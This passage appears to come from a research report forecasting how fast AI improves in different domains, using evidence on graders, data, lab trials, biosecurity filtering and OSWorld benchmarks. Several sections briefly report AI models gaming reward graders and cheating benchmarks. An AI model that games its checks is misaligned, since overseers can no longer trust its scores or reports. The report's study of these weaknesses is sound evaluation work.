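| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at t₀ |

METR's time horizons are already on a logarithmic scale, so a single straight line means exponential growth. The exponential curve on that scale means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

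A flexible curve can fit past data well and predict badly, so Epoch AI scored each curve on data it hadn't seen. It fitted the curve to the early results, predicted all the later ones, added one more result to the early set and repeated the process. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The score was the root mean square error:

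error = √(mean of (actual − predicted)²)

Epoch AI calculated it for the next result alone and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen six months in advance as the main test.

The researchers also prepared the data in four ways: using only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, or daily values interpolated between records. Interpolation prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions. The researchers also checked whether a different curve came first when they dropped single results or a tenth of the daily data at a time.

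Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML, where a single line for all models predicted best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the line for the others.

The winning curve fits a second line to reasoning models, which Epoch AI knew in 2026 had mattered. Until late 2024, a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit that line to. The split therefore describes the change of pace well but doesn't help predict the next one. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish that there was a sudden break.

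The evidence also does not isolate the effect of automatic marking. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while they answered, and had them write out their reasoning. Any of these could have contributed to the speed-up. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI had no measure of such work, so it could not make the comparison that would test Wei's claim.

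WeirdML is also scored by a program, which measures how accurately model-written code classifies data. Yet WeirdML scores showed no acceleration like that seen on the other measures. This suggests that automatic marking isn't enough to speed up progress, although WeirdML's short record may have hidden a real change. If Epoch AI is right that developers haven't focused their training on WeirdML's unusual conditions, forecasters need to know what developers are training on as well as what a computer can mark.

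### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks without a clear right answer in METR's November 2026 update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

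"Useful" is a cut-off, so a design that nearly passes counts the same as a very poor one. Both results also cover only one point in time, so models may be bad at designing evaluations but improving at it as fast as they improve at coding, as happened with computer use. Running older models on the same tasks would show whether they are.

There is some evidence of steady progress without automatic marking. People rated the answers to the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, and success rates still rose from year to year. But those tasks came with all the necessary information, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring.

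Some researchers expect the gap to last. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common version of their argument, which is about research taste, the ability to pick ideas that will turn out to matter. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, and finding out takes years. On this view, AI judges, human preferences and simulated research can't replace the real outcome.

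The argument is weaker than it seems, because human researchers face the same delay and still acquire taste, partly by learning from colleagues and from the history of their field. Developers could likewise train a model to judge old ideas whose outcomes are known, although its training data may already include those outcomes.

Benchmarks are likely to miss this kind of gap. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, contains too few tasks that are hard to grade, and so may overstate how well AI handles long projects. METR also points out that any task a program can grade can be used for training. Benchmark designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than developers' training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability.

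*Benchmarking Real Work* suggests a faster way to collect hard-to-grade tasks. An engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough brief before starting a job. An AI model later turns the finished work into tests and marking criteria. Because the engineer has just done the job, they can check those criteria much faster than someone new to it could.

### Rewards without an automatic check

Developers already train models on work that no simple program can mark. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model then scores new answers in place of the automatic check. It needs no answer key and can mark thousands of answers an hour.

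A written marking scheme makes the grading more explicit. Suppose the scheme for a question about ending a lease has three criteria: giving the correct notice period (3 points), explaining the rules on deposits (2 points) and using plain language (1 point). A grader model decides whether the answer meets each one. An answer that meets the first and third gets 4 points out of 6, a reward of 0.67. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies marking schemes to tasks that have no automatic check, while *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) bases rewards for open-ended writing on reference texts.

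A model may learn to get high scores from the grader without giving good answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. Its remedy is to train a reward model to recognise expert writing. But a trained grader still makes mistakes, and training a model against it rewards answers that exploit them.

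### Does skill carry over?

Even if answers in a domain can't be checked well, models might improve in it by training on other domains. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the training questions and the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only been pretrained, and trained each version on 5,000 questions. The questions came from mathematics contests, a mixture of academic fields or ordinary conversations. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with an answer key or from a reward model that was not given the key.

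| Questions and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Mixed fields, answer key | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
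| Mixed fields, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The two conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to another model's.

Training on mathematics questions with an answer key substantially improved performance on other tasks. Measured in log-odds, it produced 63% of the gain from training on conversations on AlpacaEval 2, and 68% on Arena-Hard. It also raised the programming score by 24 points, though the training questions contained almost no programming.

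Training on more checkable questions didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics questions. By contrast, training on more conversation questions with a reward model kept raising the conversation scores.

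Skill also carried over from conversation to mathematics, which is harder to reconcile with Wei's claim. The model that practised only on conversations, without an answer key, almost matched the mathematics-trained model on MATH500. Most of its improvement came from fewer reasoning errors, so better formatting doesn't explain the result. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. The mathematics-trained model kept a small lead on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, where a grader's mistakes should do the most harm.

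Developers can combine the two methods. A version trained on equal numbers of mathematics and conversation questions, with an answer key to grade the mathematics and the reward model to grade the conversation, scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 76.3% on Arena-Hard.

These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a few hours of training, so they may not predict the results of the far longer training runs used for frontier models. Writing whichever of two chat replies an AI judge prefers is also much easier than making a research decision that takes years to prove right. If larger models follow the same pattern, training on checkable tasks will improve their other work at first and then stop helping, and further progress on that other work will depend on better graders.

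## Training data and slow experiments

A developer can only train a model on work that someone has recorded or that a machine can generate. Programmers record most of their work by doing it, while laboratory biologists record much less and can take days or weeks to get a new result.

### What each domain has on record

When programmers fix a bug in an open-source project, they usually leave behind the bug report, the faulty code, the corrected code and a test that only the corrected code passes. AI developers can turn that record into a training task with little extra work.

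Mathematicians have published far less text than programmers have, but computers can generate more mathematical training data. A program can multiply x − 3 by x + 7 to get x² + 4x − 21, which gives a factorisation problem with a known answer. In harder mathematics, a model can try to prove thousands of statements in Lean, and developers can keep the proofs that pass Lean's checks. Many of the generated problems are routine, though, so the supply of useful ones is limited.

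Security researchers publish practice exercises with worked solutions, public databases list known flaws, and the patch that fixes a flaw shows where it was.

A laboratory paper, by contrast, mostly describes the procedure that finally worked. It leaves out most failed attempts and the skills people learn by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks have the same gap, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data instead.

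| Domain | What is publicly recorded | What is usually missing | What new data requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, its past versions, bug reports, tests | Private code, reasons for design decisions | Computer time |
| Mathematics | Papers, textbooks, contest solutions, Lean proofs | Failed attempts | Computer time |
| Cyber security | Exercises, known flaws, patches | Full records of real intrusions | Computer time and a copy of the target |
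| Protein design | Protein sequences and measured structures | Most designs that failed | Computer time, then laboratory tests |
| Laboratory work | Published methods and results | Failed experiments, tacit knowledge | Staff, materials, and days or weeks |
| Driving | Some recordings, with far more held by companies | Rare dangerous events | Vehicles and miles |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that software and mathematics will benefit especially from AI because they have fewer experimental bottlenecks. It also predicts that by 2030 the physical side of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side.

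### A power law for data

Machine-learning researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error = k / n^0.3

Here n is the amount of relevant data and k is a constant for the domain. The exponent varies with the kind of data, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, however much data the domain started with.

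A fixed amount of new data helps a data-poor domain far more than a data-rich one. Suppose one domain has 1 billion tokens of data and another has 1,000 billion, and each gains 10 billion. The first domain then has 11 times as much data, which cuts its error by 51%. The second has 1% more, which cuts its error by 0.3%.

The rate of improvement therefore depends on the percentage by which the data grows each year. According to Epoch AI, datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year. With the exponent above, that would cut error by 26% a year. If a laboratory field's data grew by 20% a year, its error would fall by only about 5% a year. A domain with little data is behind, but it improves more slowly only if its data also grows by a smaller percentage.

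At 20% a year, an elevenfold increase would take about 13 years. A developer who gained access to a company's private archive, or to a laboratory that ran thousands of experiments in parallel, might achieve the same increase in a single training run. Extrapolating from the domain's earlier record would miss that jump.

Some evidence suggests that biological data follows this kind of pattern. While developing GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, OpenAI found that performance improved predictably as models and datasets grew, much as it does for language models. Because both grew together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of data. The formula also doesn't account for skills that carry over from other domains. It assumes that the new data contains what the model lacks, but another million papers about successful experiments would teach a model little about failed ones.

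### Answering biology questions

"Progress in biology" can mean answering questions, designing molecules or doing laboratory work. AI is furthest ahead at answering questions, where it can draw on a huge written record. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

People with little biology experience can also use models to answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, each did longer computing tasks in one condition.

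Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The conditions somewhat favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Deciding what experiment to run next is harder for AI than answering questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an AI agent saw the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next step. The researchers graded its answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

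OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with 95% intervals of roughly 33% to 49%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so they seem to have trouble judging which facts matter, a kind of judgment that published papers seldom record.

The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed trivially. Agreement with the laboratory is also an imperfect standard, since its scientists may not have made the best choice.

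### Designing proteins

Protein designers have unusually good public data. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive founded in 1971, holds more than 200,000 measured structures of proteins and related molecules. Many took months of laboratory work, but a model can learn from all of them without repeating that work. Specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, were trained on this archive.

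On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests that found evidence that the designs bound to five targets. Attaching to a chosen target is an early requirement for many drugs.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit the five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The gap is too large to be chance, but the figures come from different experiments, and some targets are much easier to bind than others.

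A second experiment started from proteins that already bound their targets. The models redesigned the binding regions of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound (70%). Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound (66%). A working antibody gives the designer a much better starting point, so these higher rates don't show greater skill than the 10.9%.

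OpenAI also used MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a required feature. Its latest internal model met the test's standards for structure with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's lead in a laboratory. OpenAI warned in its account of GPT-4b micro that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a model that scores better may not be more useful in practice.

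The results suggest that a general-purpose model can come close to a specialised one in a part of biology with good public data. They don't imply equally fast progress in medicine. Epoch AI notes that any drug that completes clinical trials and is approved by 2030 is already in development.

### Working in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks related to producing a virus. The staff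 who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was well within what chance could produce. The difference in growing cells was borderline significant (P = 0.059), though participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model covering all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

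The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but only nine people finished the core tasks. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other forecasters were too optimistic as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* According to the trial paper, the survey's forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Models' high scores on virology questions had not led to comparable success in the lab.

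Tacit knowledge is one explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, focusing on a core task in which participants had to choose materials and a method at a computer before starting the hands-on work.

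Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

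The overall success rate is the product of the two stages:

29/60 × 12/29 = 12/60 = 20%

If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had been as skilled at the hands-on work as those 29, their success rate would have doubled to 41%. Better plans could not have raised it further. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, which would make 41% too high. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could well show a larger benefit. Nobody can calculate a growth rate for this kind of help until researchers repeat the trial with newer models.

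Even with good advice, laboratory work produces information slowly. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose a positive result is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, one positive result raises its probability to 67%, and it takes five independent ones to pass 95%. Researchers can run the repeats at the same time, but they can't choose the next experiment until the results are in.

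Researchers use AI heavily, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

### Driving and robotics

Self-driving developers also need physical data, and failures, the most useful events, become rarer as their systems improve. If a system fails once every 100 miles, a developer can collect 1,000 failures in 100,000 miles. Once it fails only every 10,000 miles, collecting that many takes 10 million miles.

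Testing has the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used the US death rate, r, of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when N is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

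Tesla's customers cover that distance far sooner, so a shortage of miles can't fully explain why its system's reliability took 20 months to double in METR's comparison. The software also has to run on a computer in the car, which limits the model's size. Simulators can supply rare events, but only the kinds their designers thought to include.

Robotics has less training data to start from. The internet has many videos of people folding shirts, but they don't record the forces or joint movements that a robot needs to reproduce. If a person guides a robot through each demonstration, a million 30-second demonstrations take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Commercial robots could collect such data as they worked, so robotics is another domain where a new source of data could produce a jump in capability.

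### Hazardous data and blocked answers

Developers remove some biology data from training sets. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block some questions. These measures can lower public models' biology scores, even on questions that AI could easily learn to answer.

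Two 2025 studies tested filtering by training models with and without the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that filtering removed dangerous biological knowledge without measurably harming unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, even with 300 million tokens of additional training text, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

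Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported a smaller effect. Filtering cut accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Both studies used models much less capable than today's frontier models, which may be able to work out more of the missing information themselves.

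Refusals can even make progress appear to reverse. Suppose an old model answers every question on a test and gets 60% right. Its successor gets 80% right on the questions it answers but refuses half of them. If refusals count as wrong, the successor scores only 40%. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals this way when they tested models alone on one of their virology tasks.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. On the questions they did answer, both scored higher than a newer model that SecureBio was testing before release. Leaving refusals out of the score is fairer to models that refuse often, but it can overstate their ability if they refuse harder questions more often.

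Testers can avoid part of the problem by asking developers to switch off the blocking. OpenAI did this for SecureBio, whose *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored higher than any previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests. Active Site's trial also used models without safety classifiers, so blocked questions are unlikely to explain why its participants gained so little.

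Nobody can switch off data filtering in the same way, because the model never learned the material that was removed. To measure the effect of filtering, a developer has to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is expensive at frontier scale. Without that comparison, a forecaster could mistake a developer's caution for a limit on what AI can learn, and be surprised when a less cautious developer releases a model that scores much higher.

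## Where developers spend money and effort

Training tasks, graders and expert-written data all cost money, and developers choose which kinds of work to buy them for. How fast AI improves in a domain therefore depends partly on what AI companies think they can sell.

### How a budget becomes a growth rate

To train a model on a new kind of work, a developer needs tasks, a grader and an environment, which is a practice copy of the place where the work happens, such as a code repository or a shopping site. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at the start-ups that build environments and the AI companies that use them. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of an app as complex as Slack. According to the start-up Mechanize, training uses around $2,400 of computing power per task.

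At those prices, a copy of Slack would cost $600,000 to build ($300,000 for the copy and $1,000 for each of 300 tasks) and another $720,000 to train on. That is tiny next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI will spend on computing for research and development in 2026, according to a projection that Barber and Denain cite. Their interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Task writers need supervision, and a grader usually needs many revisions before models stop finding ways to cheat it, so gains in ability come some time after a developer decides to enter a domain.

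Capability growth also depends on whether the budget keeps growing. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 training tasks in a domain, and each doubling of that number brings the same gain in ability, much as each doubling of data cut error by a fixed proportion in the power law above.

| Year | Total if it buys 1,000 a year | Doublings that year | Total if purchases double every year | Doublings that year |
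|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.58 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.42 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 16,000 | 1.00 |

With a flat budget, progress falls to a third of its original pace by the fourth year. A steady trend in ability may therefore depend on spending that can't keep doubling forever.

AI developers are well placed to keep increasing their spending on programming. It is a huge market, according to Barber and Denain, so better coding models bring in revenue that can pay for more coding tasks to train on. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can also turn their users' work into training tasks.

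### What is known about the spending

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with companies that specialise in coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures could both be right, since the first was a plan and the second covers only some suppliers. Neither is broken down by domain. Even $1 billion is small compared with Anthropic's computing costs, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

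Developers also buy data that people write or label. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. That total isn't broken down by domain either.

The order in which developers moved into domains is clearer than how much money and effort they put into each. Mathematics and coding came first. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was the main growth area when Barber and Denain did their interviews. One founder said AI companies favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and an interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

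Developers' announcements fit this order. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted the model's ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On LifeSciBench, a life-sciences test, the score rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%.

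Benchmark gains don't reliably show where a developer spent its money and effort. Astra gained 20.6 points on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but 1.4 on another, DeepSWE. Priorities also differ between companies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, emphasises coding, finance and the sciences.

Developers also have a reason to train for the benchmarks they report. The AI company Prime Intellect pays bounties for training environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's is legitimate, but it can raise the score faster than it raises ability at the wider job the benchmark represents. Data companies also help decide which benchmarks exist. For example, Snorkel AI gave a grant to the team behind OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Anthropic then reported a score on it when launching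 Claude Fable 5.1 (Snorkel AI, 2026).

### Why cause is hard to establish

If developers pay for work that is "quantifiable", investment will rise wherever answers are easy to check. Programming has automatic tests, a vast amount of public code and paying customers, so we can't tell from its fast growth which of the three mattered most. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in domains with verifiable rewards, but those were also the domains OpenAI had chosen to train it on, so this early evidence doesn't separate the causes either.

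A better test would be a domain where results could always be checked but developers invested only after a period of neglect. If growth sped up only after they invested, good checks alone had not been enough. The test would also need a checkable domain that stayed neglected, for comparison. WeirdML, with its steady trend, may be one.

Computer use comes closest to the first kind. Programs could check AI's work on computer-use tasks from at least 2024, yet in 2025 AI was still far worse at these tasks than at software development. Developers then began buying copies of websites and office programs to train AI on. But few public recordings show people operating software click by click, so some of the money went on creating data, and even here we can't separate the effect of investment from the effect of data.

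### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld gives an AI agent a computer running Ubuntu Linux and a task such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. A program then checks the machine's final state. The typical task needs six actions and takes a person about two minutes. When researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere released the benchmark in April 2024, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%.

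The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. They are for Anthropic models working alone, with up to 100 steps per task.

| Result dated | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at launch | about 12% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
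| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The first official result above 72% came in December 2025, from an agent that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Earlier that year, when the best score was just over 40%, Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, but scores didn't reach that level until 2026.

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, the same month as the report about Anthropic's billion-dollar plan, so spending under that plan can't explain the 21-point jump from Sonnet 4. Earlier spending might.

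### Problems with the test

OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the instructions and checks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the instructions again after that, according to Epoch AI's review. Repairing broken tasks raises scores without any progress in the models. The human score of 72% comes from the original version, so a model that scores above 72% on the repaired version hasn't necessarily overtaken people.

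OSWorld also tests programming skill. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks need only typed commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A model that gets better at programming will therefore do better on OSWorld, which makes computer use look more closely tied to programming than it may be.

About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent must zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, but the check accepts any zoom level below the starting one, including an unreadable 10%. In another, the agent must look for rental cars on two dates, and it fails if it doesn't also pick noon. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 57 OSWorld attempts marked as failures and found that 10 of the verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. They didn't look for failures marked as successes, so their figure can't correct the scores.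 *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that all ten agent benchmarks it audited, including OSWorld, are highly vulnerable to cheating.

With that many errors, differences near the top mean little. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude models bunched between 83.4% and 85.4%.

### Tooling, targeted training or general progress?

Better tooling explains a good part of the early rise. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks alone and 56.0% with Agent S2.5, a program that organises the model's work on the screen. Tooling seems to matter less for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.1% alone to 81.5% with a different framework, a gain of 0.5 in log-odds compared with 1.4 for o3.

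The step limit also affects the gap between models. Sonnet 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by about 12 points when both had 15 steps, and by about 21 when both had 100.

There is also strong evidence that targeted training matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6%, higher than o3, despite having a shorter time horizon in software, so general ability can't explain the difference. In the July 2025 results, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.9%, while OpenCUA, a specialised model of the same size, scored 34.8%. In April 2026 another specialised model, Holo3, scored 80.4%, while Kimi K2.6, a general model with a result from the same day, scored 73.1%.

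Success on short tasks carries over only partly to longer ones. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. They often involve several programs, and some change while the agent is working, for example when a new email arrives. The table compares models on both tests. The new results come from a tracker run by Steel.dev. Partial credit is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

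| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 18.5% | 49.3% |

The first four models scored almost the same on the old test, but Sonnet 4.6 earned nearly twice as much partial credit as the others on the new one. Targeted training on short tasks could produce that pattern, and so could a general weakness at long tasks. General ability seems to be the present limit, because the agents operated the controls well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

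By a rough estimate, the 50% horizon for computer use as a whole has doubled every four and a half months. In March 2025 the best computer-use horizon was about 2 minutes, around a fiftieth of the 100-minute horizon for software. Fifteen months later, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks with more efficient tool calls. If every task took the median 96 minutes and the slope were METR's usual 0.6, that would put its horizon at about 20 minutes, a tenfold rise. Using METR's full range for the gap between software and computer use, 40 to 100 times, gives a doubling time of three and a half to five months.

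The time horizon for software was doubling at a similar rate, so computer use seems to have kept pace without catching up. METR had said in 2025 that it didn't know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. The estimate combines two different tests and could easily be wrong, but it doesn't show that new investment made computer use grow faster than software, which was also receiving heavy investment. The evidence that investment matters comes from the comparisons between individual models, in which targeted training clearly raised the level of ability.

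Later results on OSWorld 2.0 are hard to add to the series because the tasks and grading were repaired. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks after the repairs. On partial credit, the repairs raised Opus 5's score by 4.8 points, from 70.6% to 75.4%. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, a smaller gain of 2.5 points over Opus 5's score after the repairs.

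### What a spending decision does to a forecast

Suppose shared progress adds one unit of ability a year in some domain, and training aimed at that domain adds another, so ability has grown by two units a year. If developers stop the targeted training, growth falls to one unit, because the general model keeps improving. If they triple it, growth rises to four. The past record is the same in both cases, so forecasters can't tell which will happen by extrapolating from it.

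If one company cuts its spending on a domain, progress at the frontier may not slow as long as a rival keeps spending. A slowdown is more likely when the whole industry loses interest, as may be happening with mathematics tasks, or when budgets stop growing. Software owners can also hinder progress by restricting AI agents' access. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

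Some decisions about where to spend money and effort become public before they affect any benchmark. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners often help build training environments or tasks. A partnership is therefore a reason to allow for faster growth in that kind of work than its past results suggest, especially if developers previously neglected it.

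## Extrapolating domains separately, together or in between

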